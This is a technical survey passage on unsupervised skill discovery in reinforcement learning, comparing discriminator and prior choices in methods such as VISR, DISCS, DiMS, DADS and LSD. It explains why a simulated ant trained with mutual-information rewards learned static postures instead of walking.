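The missing 1.96 nats are the KL divergence between the true distribution and the best factored one. As the noise approaches zero, the true information grows without limit, while the factored bound levels off at log 2. Using a factored Gaussian with unit variance lowers the bound to 0.50 nats. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix would recover all 2.65 nats, but its network must output d(d+1)/2 numbers for the matrix instead of d. For a ten-dimensional latent, that means 55 numbers instead of 10.

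The loss comes from the choice of latent coordinates, not from the behaviour. Because (z₁ + z₂)/√2 is also a standard Gaussian, a policy that used z₁ in its place would produce the same behaviours equally often, and the lower bound from the factored discriminator would then reach the full 2.65 nats. The reward therefore favours policies that tie each latent coordinate to its own feature of the behaviour. This may suit a user who wants to control speed with one coordinate and heading with another, but the mutual information is the same either way.

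Relabelling the coordinates can't help when several separate latents lead to the same state. Suppose a robot with a one-dimensional latent walks forwards at a speed proportional to |z|, so that 1.5 and −1.5 give the same walk, and that its state reveals |z| to within 0.01. The true information is about 3.9 nats, only log 2 less than if every latent had its own walk. But the true distribution of z given the speed has two narrow peaks, one on either side of zero, which a single Gaussian can't match. The best-fitting Gaussian has mean 0 at every speed and standard deviation |z|. The average of −log |z| is 0.64 nats, so the discriminator gives a lower bound of only 0.64 nats on the information. With unit variance the bound is zero, and the skill reward is the same as if the policy ignored its latent.

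Training can stall here. Giving every latent its own walk would raise the reward to about 4.6 nats, so the objective strongly favours separating the two signs. But while the discriminator's mean is 0 everywhere, latents of −1.5 and 1.5 get the same reward in any given state, so the reward does not push their behaviour apart. A chance difference first has to shift the mean to one side. A discriminator that allowed two peaks would measure the information correctly, at 3.9 nats, but separating the signs would then add only another 0.69 nats, which gives the policy a weaker incentive to separate them.

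### Latents on a sphere

Multiplying out the unit-variance reward gives μ(s)·z − ½‖μ(s)‖². The first term rewards states for which μ(s) points the same way as z, and the second penalises a long μ(s). Park and colleagues derive the same split for a version that compares the first and last states of an episode. If μ(s) and z must both have length 1, the penalty is constant and only the inner product remains.

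Hansen and colleagues built VISR (variational intrinsic successor features) on this inner product. They draw the latent uniformly from the vectors of length 1, which form a circle in two dimensions and a sphere in three. The discriminator is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the spherical counterpart of a Gaussian, with density proportional to exp(κ μ(s)·z). The concentration κ, which they fix at 1, corresponds to 1/σ².

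Hansen and colleagues chose this form so that the skills could be put to use quickly. In the method of successor features, each state has a list of features φ(s), and the reward for a task is the weighted sum φ(s)·w. VISR uses μ(s) as the features and the latent as the weights. Given a real task, the program records some rewards, fits the weights to them by linear regression, and uses those weights as its latent, so it doesn't have to try out skills one at a time. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) describes the von Mises–Fisher distribution as a choice of convenience, but finds that VISR's loss comes very close to one that optimises expected performance on randomly drawn tasks.

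Hansen and colleagues tested VISR on 57 Atari games, with 250 million steps of practice without rewards and then 100,000 steps with them. They scored each game so that random play gets 0 and a human gets 100, and compared VISR with a DIAYN that they had adapted to Atari:

| Method | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| VISR, latent found by regression | 8.99 | 109.16 |
| VISR, latent found by random search | 3.45 | 63.57 |
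| DIAYN with 5 skills | 1.55 | 16.65 |
| DIAYN with 50 skills | −2.53 | −24.13 |

VISR reached human level on 12 games. Its comparison with five-skill DIAYN isn't a clean test of continuous latents, because the two methods also differ in how they choose a skill for the task. Choosing VISR's latent by random search, using the same data, removes about half of its lead in mean score. The medians are low, so the high means come from a minority of games. Before receiving any rewards, VISR did not stand out among unsupervised methods. *APS* (2021) attributes VISR's limits on harder tasks to inefficient exploration.

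Fixing the concentration at 1 also caps the bound. Even if every state reveals the latent perfectly, the bound is only 0.76 nats for two-dimensional vectors and 0.90 nats for the five-dimensional ones that VISR used on Atari. As with the unit-variance Gaussian in two dimensions, this is less than three fully distinguishable skills would give.

In their method, DISCS, Imagawa and colleagues removed the ceiling by letting the network learn κ(s) for each state, as one would learn the variance of a Gaussian. In theory log q then has no upper limit, but their program caps it at 6 log 10, or 13.8 nats. They compared DISCS with VISR and DIAYN on the simulated ant, with five runs of each, and counted how many squares of the floor the ant visited. Every discriminator received only the ant's x–y position. VISR originally used discrete actions, so they rebuilt it on a version of soft actor-critic.

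On open ground, an ant trained with VISR visited only slightly more squares than one rewarded just for acting randomly. Without the constant, the VISR discriminator's log q can't exceed 1, and training brought it close to 1. The ant therefore earned almost all the available reward while covering a small area. Imagawa and colleagues explain the result by noting that separating the skills further would have changed the reward very little.

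DISCS with its learned concentration covered far more ground than VISR in four of its five runs and failed to learn in the other. DIAYN with 10 skills also covered much more than VISR, though it learned more slowly than DISCS. A continuous latent alone was therefore no advantage over a short list of skills, and the variety appeared only when the discriminator could also express increasing confidence. The discriminators saw only the ant's x–y position, so its position had to differ between skills to earn any reward. The test doesn't show whether that confidence would have led to travel if the discriminators had also seen the joints.

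DISCS also reuses old experience. For each recorded step, it draws extra latents from the discriminator and trains the policy as though it had been following one of them. With this addition, every run on open ground succeeded, and training stayed stable when a U-shaped wall surrounded the ant. When Imagawa and colleagues drew the extra latents from the prior instead, the ant's coverage began to shrink after about a million steps, because many of those latents had little to do with the recorded behaviour.

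The best results came from two-dimensional unit vectors, which are points on a circle. Each is described by one angle, so this version of DISCS has infinitely many skills that vary only by that angle. Vectors with three or four dimensions did worse on average.

### Other priors

The choice of prior restricts the choice of discriminator. Cathomen and colleagues state the rule that q must give positive density wherever the prior does, since the program would otherwise take the logarithm of zero. The main pairs are as follows:

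| Prior over latents | Discriminator | Example | Ceiling on the average reward (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over N items | Probability for each item | DIAYN | log N |
| N(0, I) | Gaussian, unit variance | Park and colleagues' form of continuous DIAYN | d/2 |
| N(0, I) | Gaussian, learned variance | Continuous DIAYN | None |
| Uniform on a sphere | Von Mises–Fisher, κ = 1 | VISR | 0.76 (d = 2), 0.90 (d = 5) |
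| Uniform on a sphere | Von Mises–Fisher, learned κ | DISCS | None in theory |
| Dirichlet | Dirichlet | Cathomen and colleagues | None |
| Learned Gaussian mixture | Gaussian | Ma and colleagues | None |

A uniform prior on an interval can also be paired with a Gaussian discriminator, but the fit is imperfect because the Gaussian puts some of its probability outside the interval. If the latent is uniform between −1 and 1 and the policy ignores it, the best Gaussian gives an average reward of −0.18 nats per coordinate instead of zero.

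A Dirichlet distribution produces lists of positive numbers that add up to 1, such as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Its concentration parameter determines how evenly the total is shared. At 0.05, nearly all of it usually falls on one entry, so the latent behaves almost like a choice from a list. At 1, every possible division is equally likely. Cathomen and colleagues start training at 0.05 and raise the parameter steadily to 1 once the discriminator's accuracy passes a threshold, so the policy first learns separate skills and then how to blend them. They tried all the fixed priors above before settling on this approach for a four-legged robot. They judged it a good compromise between variety and recognisability, but give no scores for the alternatives.

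Ma and colleagues combine a list with a continuous latent and let training arrange the result. Their method, DiMS, draws a latent in three stages:

1. Draw a vector w from N(0, I). A network turns it into K means and K variances, one pair for each cluster of skills.
2. Choose one of the K clusters, each with probability 1/K.
3. Draw the continuous latent z from the Gaussian that belongs to that cluster.

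The policy receives w, the cluster number and z. DiMS learns the network in stage 1 as part of a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses each visited state into a latent and reconstructs the state from it. The encoder also serves as the discriminator, and the policy gets a higher reward for reaching states that the encoder maps close to z. The published formula puts a minus sign on this reward, which contradicts the explanation beside it. A separate bonus for unfamiliar states starts high and shrinks during training.

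DiMS learns its prior, but it avoids the direct form of the collapse that DIAYN's fixed prior was meant to prevent. The clusters keep equal probabilities, and training changes only their positions in the latent space. These positions are fitted to the states the agent has visited, not to the skill reward, so a cluster with poor skills is still sampled as often as the others. Two clusters could still end up in the same place. Ma and colleagues added w to make this less likely, since it lets the clusters move to different parts of the environment from one draw to the next. In a maze with a narrow passage, changing w moved the clusters from room to room, including two rooms that are hard to reach.

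The main test was the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, which has 12 tasks for a simulated walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. Each of 11 methods trained for 2 million steps without a task reward, then had 100,000 steps on each task. The skill-discovery methods spent the first 4,000 of those 100,000 steps trying a new random skill every 100 steps. With ten runs per task, DiMS had the best overall score. Compared with CIC, the next-best skill-discovery method, it did better with the arm (p = 0.03) and slightly worse with the walker. DIAYN scored noticeably higher than in the benchmark's original tests because Ma and colleagues returned the robot to its starting position before trying each skill.

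These scores measure how well a chosen skill adapts to a task, not how distinct the skills are. The evidence that the mixture itself helps is that a version of DiMS with a learned list of codes in its place scored lower. Ma and colleagues did not report a version with a single Gaussian, so their experiment suggests that a mixture works better than a list but does not show whether it improves on the ordinary N(0, I) prior.

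## Point-mass experiments on how flexible the discriminator should be

A Gaussian discriminator can learn its mean, its spread, both or neither. Choi and colleagues compared these options, partly on a point mass, a simulated object that the policy pushes around an arena. In two dimensions, its position can be plotted to show which places a discriminator has assigned to which skill.

### Goal-reaching with learned goals

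In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy receives a target state along with the current one, and its reward rises as it gets closer to the target. Choi and colleagues show that this is a special case of the skill reward. Let the latent have the same coordinates as the state, and fix the discriminator at N(s, σ²I), so that its best guess of the latent is always the state itself. The Gaussian reward then becomes

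r = −‖z − s‖²/(2σ²) + constant,

which is ordinary goal-reaching with z as the target. Continuous DIAYN replaces s with a learned function μ(s). The policy still has a target, but the target is now any state for which μ(s) is close to z, and the discriminator's training determines which states those are.

The fixed version's reward never changes during training, which makes it stable, but its bound on the mutual information can be very loose. For example, if an agent always stops exactly twice as far out as its target, the target can be worked out exactly from where it stops, yet the agent's reward falls as targets get more distant.

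The equivalence also depends on what counts as reaching a goal. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes being at the goal as much as possible, being there at one exact moment, and getting there at least once before a deadline. The paper proves that the best policy can differ between these criteria. For example, an agent that has to cross a river may do better to risk a jump that rarely succeeds or to take a slow bridge, depending on the criterion. Each criterion has its own matching skill objective. DIAYN rewards every step, so it most resembles the objective for being at the goal as much as possible.

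### How a free discriminator can carve up the states

With μ(s) = s, neighbouring targets correspond to neighbouring places, but a learned μ doesn't have to preserve this. Park and colleagues note that the mutual information has infinitely many optima, because relabelling the states reversibly leaves it unchanged. With 20 skills, for example, each skill could have a single patch of floor, or the floor could be divided into 200 pieces with ten scattered pieces for each skill. Both arrangements give a mutual information of log 20 if the agent stays on the floor assigned to its current skill.

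Scattered pieces are most likely to arise early in training, when the policy barely responds to its latent and the positions it visits are nearly random. Choi and colleagues argue that a neural network can fit such data much faster than the policy can improve. Suppose skill 7 passes the left wall twice, and skill 12 passes between those two paths. A flexible network can assign a thin strip to skill 12 between two strips assigned to skill 7. The policy then earns reward for staying in strips that came from chance movements in the first few episodes.

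Giving the discriminator a little flexibility can be harmless. In another point-mass test, Choi and colleagues multiplied the position by a random matrix and allowed the discriminator's mean to be any linear function of the result. With latents drawn uniformly from a rectangle, training undid the effect of the matrix, apart from a rotation or reflection. This also worked when the matrix turned two coordinates into ten. A linear function can stretch or rotate the space of positions, but it can't cut it into pieces.

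### Spectral normalisation

Spectral normalisation limits how steep a network can be but still lets it learn curved boundaries. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues developed it in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) for image generators that learn by trying to fool a discriminator. If that discriminator separates real from generated images perfectly, its slope can fall to zero, which gives the generator no information about how to improve.

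The method divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Common activation functions don't lengthen differences either, so the whole network f satisfies

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖.

This is a Lipschitz condition with constant 1. Choi and colleagues tried several limits, up to 7, and found that 2 worked best in most cases.

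When the skills are discrete, the Lipschitz condition forces some distance between them. The discriminator gives each skill a score, and the difference between two scores is the logarithm of their odds. If it is 90 per cent confident in one skill at one state and 90 per cent confident in another skill at a second state, this difference must change by at least 2 log 9, or about 4.4, between the two states. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, it can change by at most √2 per unit of distance, so the states must be at least 3.1 units apart. An unrestricted discriminator can be equally confident in different skills at states that are arbitrarily close together.

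Choi and colleagues trained DIAYN on the two-dimensional point mass with and without this restriction. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the discriminator's first guess was the right skill:

| Number of skills | Accuracy, unrestricted | Accuracy, smoothed | Objective, unrestricted | Objective, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.96 | −0.38 | −0.14 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.96 | −0.86 | −0.24 |
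| 50 | 0.83 | 0.78 | −1.02 | −1.15 |

With 20 skills, both versions of the discriminator identified the skill more than 90 per cent of the time, but only the smoothed one divided the arena into orderly regions. The unrestricted one's regions had jagged borders, which the paper attributes to overfitting on the near-random early data.

Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of diversity. At best it gives a rough count of distinguishable behaviours. If some skills are exact duplicates and the discriminator makes no other errors, accuracy equals the number of different behaviours divided by the number of skills, so an accuracy of 0.91 with 20 skills could mean about 18 behaviours. Accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart the behaviours are, or on whether each occupies one region or several fragments.

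The objective separates the two versions more clearly because it penalises confident mistakes. The published values seem to omit the constant log N, which would make the maximum 0. If so, the discriminator gave the correct skill a geometric mean probability of 0.42 without smoothing and 0.79 with it. But a policy that perfectly followed a jagged map would also score 0.

The experiment gives only limited support for smoothing. Choi and colleagues didn't test whether the orderly skills were more useful, and with 50 skills smoothing did slightly worse, perhaps because fitting so many regions into one arena requires steep borders. Lintunen (2025) also describes smoothing as a remedy for overfitting to random skills in *VendiRL*, but finds a lack of research on how much flexibility to give up in exchange.

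Lintunen measures diversity with the Vendi Score, which starts from a table of similarities between skills, where 1 means identical. Dividing the table by the number of skills, taking the entropy of its eigenvalues and raising e to that power gives an effective number of skills. Two skills with a similarity of 0.99 count as only 1.03 skills, even if a discriminator can always tell them apart. But the user has to choose the similarity function. One demonstration defined similarity as overlap between the skills' states, and eight random skills scored 2.6 while eight trained with a mutual-information reward scored 7.6. A score based on overlap has the same weakness as discriminator accuracy, because it treats skills separated by a tiny gap as completely different.

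### Learning only the variance

In Choi and colleagues' windy point-mass environment, the fitted spread was 0.368 on the calm axis and 1.648 on the windy axis, where a random force of up to 40 in either direction acted at every step. The arena extends only 1.5 units from its centre, so the larger spread means the agent had almost no control along the windy axis.

Because the Gaussian reward squares each error relative to its spread, the same miss costs 20 times as much on the calm axis as on the windy one. (Choi and colleagues summarise the reward using plain distances divided by σ, which gives a ratio of 4.5.)

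This creates a feedback loop, because the best-fitting variance is the average squared error. As the agent improves along one axis, the variance there shrinks, so the remaining errors lower the reward more and the policy concentrates on them further. Where the agent keeps missing, the variance grows and its errors lower the reward less. In the ten-dimensional version, the wind was absent on the first axis and reached 99 in either direction on the last. The loop helped there by steering the policy away from targets it couldn't reach.

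A more flexible discriminator could do harm where control is possible but slow to learn. An ant can bend a knee almost immediately, but it has to coordinate all its legs before it can control its position on the floor. Early in training, its position would look as uncontrollable as the windy axis. The objective rewards precision in knee angle and position equally, so training tends to reduce whichever error is easier to halve. The point-mass test couldn't reveal this problem because it had no axis that was merely slow to learn.

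### Latent goal reaching

The average skill reward depends on the type of latent and discriminator, which makes it hard to compare methods. Choi and colleagues proposed a measure called latent goal reaching, which works as follows:

1. Choose a target state.
2. Give it to the discriminator and take the mean latent that it predicts.
3. Run the policy with that latent.
4. Measure the squared distance between the final state and the target.

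For robots, they compared only velocities. The targets came from separate policies they trained to move at set speeds, with 294 target states each for the ant and the humanoid and 42 for the half-cheetah. A second version starts from a random latent, runs the policy and compares the latent with the discriminator's best guess. The score is accuracy for a list of skills and squared error, where lower is better, for continuous latents.

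Choosing a latent this way works only for goals similar to what the policy encountered in training. Park and colleagues trained a point agent in ten-step episodes with latents from N(0, I), then gave it 100 steps to reach each goal. It reached every goal when goals were within 10 units of the start along each axis, but only 35 per cent when they were within 40 units and 15 per cent when they were within 80. In the 40-unit test, the latents selected using the discriminator had an average length of 3.84. Only about 6 in 10,000 latents drawn from the prior are at least that long, so the policy had rarely been trained on such latents.

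Choi and colleagues used both versions to compare discriminators on the robots, with three runs per setting. They also tested hindsight relabelling, which reuses old episodes much as DISCS does, but with a latent that the discriminator infers from the final state. With five-dimensional latents and a learned variance, the errors were as follows:

| Robot | Latent error, neither technique | Latent error, smoothing and relabelling | Velocity error, neither technique | Velocity error, smoothing and relabelling |
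|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0.172 | 0.017 | 1.251 | 1.352 |
| Ant | 0.427 | 0.039 | 0.306 | 0.463 |
| Humanoid | 0.147 | 0.026 | 0.538 | 0.203 |

The latent error fell sharply on all three robots, but only the humanoid got closer to its target velocities, and the ant got further away. The same conflict could also appear with large numbers of skills. With 1,000 skills, relabelling raised the accuracy for the humanoid from 10 to 76 per cent, but its velocity error rose from 0.325 to 1.569.

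Adding latent dimensions helped only up to a point. The latents in these tests were uniform between −1 and 1, so always guessing 0 would give an average squared error of 0.333 per coordinate, which appears to be the scale of the published figures. Even with smoothing and relabelling, the error approached that level as the number of dimensions grew:

| Latent dimensions | Half-cheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
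|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.017 | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 0.162 | 0.184 | 0.072 |
| 20 | 0.294 | 0.320 | 0.340 |

With 20-dimensional latents, the policies' behavior barely reflected the latents at all. The half-cheetah's total objective fell from 5.80 with five dimensions to 0.73 with 20, less than the 2.72 it reached with two. A more flexible discriminator didn't help either. On the ant, a mixture of eight Gaussians gave larger latent errors than a smoothed single Gaussian at every latent size.

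In a follow-up with ten runs per method, Gu, Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *Braxlines*, compared the two ends of the range directly. Every discriminator saw only the robot's velocity. They estimated the mutual information between latent and velocity by sorting the velocities into bins, which avoids using the discriminator as the judge:

| Method | Half-cheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
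| Goal-reaching, fixed discriminator | 1.63 | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| DIAYN, eight skills | 1.82 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| Continuous DIAYN, two dimensions | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Continuous DIAYN came last on every robot, although on the half-cheetah its gap to goal-reaching was within the variation between runs. A network that can learn any μ(s) can also learn the simple one that goal-reaching uses, so the problem was probably training rather than what the discriminator could represent.

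Gu and colleagues also found that smoothing substantially improved DIAYN on the ant and the humanoid, again with discriminators that took only velocity as input. In Park and colleagues' later ant experiments, skills trained with smoothing alone still covered little ground. A smooth discriminator requires some minimum distance between skills, but once μ(s) matches the latent, travelling further earns no extra reward.

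## The simulated ant that learned poses instead of walking

The clearest documented case of skills that differ only slightly is from Park and colleagues' 2022 experiments on a simulated ant. The ant has four legs and can travel in any direction across a flat floor, so one would expect a varied set of skills to include walking to different places. Continuous DIAYN instead taught it to hold different postures near its starting point. DADS, a method based on a related form of mutual information, produced the same result.

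### How DADS differs from DIAYN

*Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (Sharma, Gu and colleagues, 2019) introduced DADS, a method designed to produce skills with predictable outcomes. DIAYN's discriminator predicts the latent from a state, while DADS trains a model q(s′|s,z) to predict the next state from the current state and the latent. After training, a planner can use this model to simulate where each latent would lead and choose one for a new task without further learning.

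DADS maximises the mutual information between the latent and the next state, given the current state:

I(S′;Z|S) = H(S′|S) − H(S′|S,Z).

This is high when the next state is hard to predict without the latent and easy to predict with it. To estimate it, the program draws L other latents z₁, …, z_L from the prior (500 of them when latents are continuous) and sets the reward to

r = log q(s′|s,z) − log [(1/L) Σ q(s′|s,zᵢ)].

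A step therefore earns a high reward if the model considers it much more likely under the current latent than under the average alternative.

This estimate can reward an ant for standing still. Suppose each latent has its own pose and the ant is already holding one. The current state then identifies the latent, so the next state adds no information about it and the exact value of I(S′;Z|S) is zero. But the program draws its comparison latents from the whole prior, including latents that don't fit the current pose. If the model predicts that most of them would move the ant towards other poses, staying put looks distinctive and earns a high reward. Sharma and colleagues call sampling from the prior crude, but consider it reasonable for locomotion, where they want every skill to work from any state.

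### The experiment

Park and colleagues drew two-dimensional latents from N(0, I) and gave continuous DIAYN a Gaussian discriminator with unit variance. The discriminator received the whole state, including the ant's x–y position, orientation and joint angles. They normalised each state variable using its mean and standard deviation over 10,000 episodes of random actions. Each method trained for 2 million episodes of 200 steps, or 400 million steps in total. They ran every experiment eight times and tuned the discount factor and entropy weight separately for each method.

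State coverage was the number of 1 × 1 squares of floor the ant entered over 200 episodes with randomly drawn latents. With DIAYN and DADS, the ant stayed close to the start, and raising the latent to five dimensions didn't make it walk. VISR did no better, and neither did APS, which adds a bonus for unfamiliar states to VISR's reward. The only earlier method that made the ant travel far without hand-picked features was IBOL, from 2021, which first trains a lower-level controller to make distant states easier to reach.

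Floor coverage is still a standard measure for this robot. *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) reports the share of floor cells that the ant visits, counting only cells within 30 units of the start along each axis. The measure doesn't count turning, jumping or flipping, so a low score alone doesn't show that an ant's skills are alike.

Park and colleagues also measured the distance between the first and last states of an episode, this time using all the normalised state variables. On both the ant and the half-cheetah, this distance was smaller after DIAYN or DADS training than under a random policy. This suggests that training made the robots hold still, because if it had had no effect, they would probably have moved about as much as they did under the random policy. Park and colleagues explain that the latent is easier to recover from a static, predictable episode.

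A test with hurdles supports the same conclusion. Park and colleagues trained eight discrete skills on the half-cheetah, then trained a higher-level controller to combine them, with one point for each hurdle the robot jumped. Controllers using DIAYN or DADS skills scored lower after 2 million episodes of skill training than after 500,000.

### Why a centimetre can score as much as ten metres

*Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) attributes the static skills to the scale invariance of mutual information, which stays the same when every distance is stretched or shrunk.

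Suppose the ant's final position is proportional to a one-dimensional latent drawn from N(0, 1), plus Gaussian noise. If the ant moves 1 centimetre per unit of latent and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, the mutual information between latent and position is ½ log(1 + 10²), or 2.31 nats. It is the same if the ant moves 10 metres per unit with 1 metre of noise, because it depends only on the ratio of movement to noise.

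The unit-variance discriminator also gives both ants the same reward. Its best estimate of the latent has an average squared error of 1/101 in each case, so the average reward is ½(1 − 1/101), or 0.495 nats, out of a maximum of 0.5 for a one-dimensional latent. An ant that has learned to shift by a centimetre can therefore gain at most another 0.005 nats, even by learning to walk.

With so little difference in reward, the outcome depends on which behaviour is easier to learn, and holding a pose is easier than coordinating all the legs to walk. DIAYN also scores every state in the episode. If the ant reaches its pose after 10 steps, the discriminator can predict the latent from that pose for the remaining 190. A walking ant starts in the same place under every latent, so its position is of little use for predicting the latent until its path separates from those of other skills. Walking also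 swings the joints back and forth, which makes their angles less reliable for this prediction.

### Choosing the features by hand

A common remedy is to show the discriminator only the ant's x–y position. Sharma and colleagues call this restriction on the features the x–y prior, though it is unrelated to the prior over latents. In DADS, they applied it by having the model predict only x–y coordinates. They also gave it to DIAYN for comparison and wrote that DIAYN needed it to learn a competitive set of navigation skills.

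Even with this help, the ant took quite different paths from one episode to the next under the same DIAYN latent, while DADS skills were much more repeatable. A higher-level controller could combine DADS skills to reach goals on the floor, but it couldn't do this with DIAYN skills. With the x–y prior, DADS also learned more varied paths from a two-dimensional continuous latent than from a list of 20 skills, and the direction of travel changed smoothly with the latent.

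Other researchers have chosen different features. In *One After Another*, Shafiullah and Pinto (2022) used the agent's velocity as the features for their own method as well as for DIAYN and a later version of DADS, and they described a good choice of features as crucial for success. Gu and colleagues' toolkit requires the user to specify the features whenever it trains a discriminator.

The drawback is a narrower range of skills. An ant trained with the x–y prior gains no extra reward for turning on the spot or flipping over, because neither changes its position. The prior doesn't remove the scale problem either, since skills a few centimetres apart on the floor can still be fully recognisable. Park and colleagues tested a version of DIAYN that used the x–y prior and hid the position from the policy, but it still didn't learn to travel far.

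### Rewarding distance instead

Park and colleagues proposed Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), which rewards distance directly. They started from the unit-variance Gaussian reward in the form that VIC uses, where the discriminator compares the first and last states of an episode. A network φ converts each state to a vector with as many coordinates as the latent, and the discriminator's guess is the difference

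Δ = φ(s_T) − φ(s₀).

Multiplying out the Gaussian reward gives

−½‖z − Δ‖² = Δ·z − ½‖Δ‖² − ½‖z‖².

The alignment term Δ·z rewards Δ for pointing the same way as the latent z, and the norm term ½‖Δ‖² penalises the length of Δ. LSD drops the norm term and maximises the average of Δ·z.

This alone would let the network increase the reward by multiplying its outputs by a large number while the ant stood still. LSD therefore uses spectral normalisation to impose the Lipschitz condition on φ, which limits its slope to 1. The length of Δ can then never exceed the distance between the first and last states, so once φ reaches this limit, the ant has to travel further to increase the reward.

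To give the policy feedback during the episode, they split Δ into its changes from one step to the next. The reward for a single step is

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z,

and these rewards add up to Δ·z over the episode. LSD no longer estimates mutual information.

The table shows the effect of the change by applying each reward to the earlier example, with the ant starting at position 0 and position in metres as the only state variable. "Smoothed DIAYN" limits the slope of the discriminator's mean to 1 but keeps the norm term.

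| Movement per unit of latent | Noise | Mutual information (nats) | DIAYN, unit variance (nats) | Smoothed DIAYN (nats) | LSD reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 1 mm | 2.31 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 1 m | 10 cm | 2.31 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 1 |
| 10 m | 1 m | 2.31 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 10 |

With smoothing, the ant gets almost no reward for centimetre movements, but it also gets no extra reward for going beyond about a metre. LSD's reward keeps growing with distance. It is also unaffected by the noise in this example, because random position errors average out of Δ·z. An ant whose final positions scattered by 5 metres would still score 10 on average, so LSD puts less direct pressure on skills to be repeatable.

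### How well LSD worked

With LSD, the ant learned to walk in almost every direction and covered more floor than with any other method in the comparison, including those with hand-picked features. Park and colleagues also trained controllers to steer the ant and the humanoid to goals, and the controllers using LSD skills earned the most reward. For the ant, φ depended mainly on x–y position and hardly at all on the joint angles. A leg swings back after every stride, so its angle can't keep growing over an episode the way distance travelled can.

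An ablation study, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, tested three features of LSD's reward:

- Its use of a plain inner product, instead of DIAYN's squared distance or VISR's inner product of unit vectors.
- Its use of the change in φ between two states, instead of φ at a single state or φ applied to the difference between the states.
- The slope limit on φ.

Park and colleagues tried every combination on the ant, and coverage fell sharply when any one of the three was missing.

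LSD can also choose a latent for a goal without further training. To travel from state s to goal g, the program takes the direction from φ(s) to φ(g) and scales the latent to a typical length, about 1.25 in two dimensions. It repeats this at every step. Park and colleagues compared this with DIAYN's way of reaching goals on PointGoal, the point-agent test described earlier. The figures are success rates:

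| Goal range along each axis | LSD | DIAYN, random starts | DIAYN, fixed start, position hidden from policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to 10 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| −20 to 20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| −40 to 40 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| −80 to 80 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

LSD trained from random starts, so the middle column is the closest match. When the point had to reach four goals in sequence, each up to 40 units away along each axis, LSD reached an average of 3.85 of them, and neither version of DIAYN averaged more than 0.57.

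PointGoal tests whether skills still work beyond the area where they were trained. It can't test for static postures, because a point has no joints to pose. An LSD latent corresponds to a direction that the point can follow for as long as it needs to, so reaching distant goals doesn't require unfamiliar latents, as it does with DIAYN.

### Where LSD's skills become alike

LSD can reward a policy that ignores its latent. If every skill ends in the same state, the average reward is Δ multiplied by the average latent. With DIAYN's usual codes for N skills, which have a 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere, the average latent has 1/N in every position. Suppose 16 skills all run 32 metres to the same spot, and the first coordinate of φ is the distance run. The average reward is then 32/16, or 2, and the policy can raise it by running to a more distant spot in every skill. DIAYN's reward for such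 a policy would be zero.

Park and colleagues identified this problem mathematically and changed the codes to avoid it. Each skill's code has a 1 in its own position and −1/(N − 1) in the others, so the codes average to zero and skills that all end in the same place get no reward on average. With 16 of these codes, the ant learned five ways of walking, six rotations, three poses and two flips.

With continuous latents, the problem is instead that skills can merge. When Park and colleagues gave the ant latents with three, four or five dimensions, it still learned mainly to walk, and some latents sent it in the same direction as others. They attribute this to the floor having only two dimensions. Skills can also merge with two-dimensional latents, because LSD's best policy depends only on the direction of z. For example, (0.5, 0.5) and (2, 2) both send the ant as far as possible in the same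 direction.

METRA, a later distance-based method, has the same weakness. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues argue in *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization* (2025) that it struggles to separate similar skills because it ignores the length of the latent. Their alternative treats the latent as a target point and rewards the agent for getting closer to it, so short and long latents lead to different places. Cathomen and colleagues point out that rewarding distance also produces skills that move as fast as possible, even where that isn't desirable.

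LSD also depends on how the designer scales the state. If a variable hardly changes under random actions, dividing it by its standard deviation gives it a large weight in the distance. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the shape of the reachable region in the normalised state space affects which skills LSD learns. Mutual information is unaffected by this scaling only because it ignores distance.

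Park, Lee and colleagues found a clear failure of this kind with a simulated robot arm and an object on a table. When they gave LSD the whole state, it learned to move the arm and ignore the object, since moving the arm already changed the state a great deal. The original LSD experiments with this arm had succeeded using only the object's position, a hand-picked feature. LSD's advantage on the ant also did not carry over to a simulated kitchen with 13 possible tasks, where 16 LSD skills completed two tasks on average, compared with four for DIAYN and none for DADS.

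### The moving ants of 2018

However, DIAYN's original ants did move, by jumping and walking in curves. When Eysenbach and colleagues scored each skill on how far it took the ant from its starting point, some did well, while VIME, which trains a single policy to explore, did poorly. They gave the discriminator the centre of mass alone in only one experiment, the navigation task, so hand-picked features don't explain the other results.

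The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Eysenbach and colleagues, 2018 | Park and colleagues, 2022 | Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | Discrete list | Continuous, 2 or 5 dimensions | 16 discrete skills |
| State | 111 numbers | Normalised, includes x–y position | Normalised, includes x–y position |
| Longest episode | 1,000 steps | 200 steps | 200 steps |
| Ant behaviour with DIAYN | Jumping, walking in curves | Static postures | Static postures |

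The type of latent doesn't explain the difference. In a 2023 study, DIAYN and DADS with discrete skills learned only poses on the ant and the half-cheetah, again over eight runs. That study shared a lead researcher and much of its code with the 2022 study, so it was not an independent replication.

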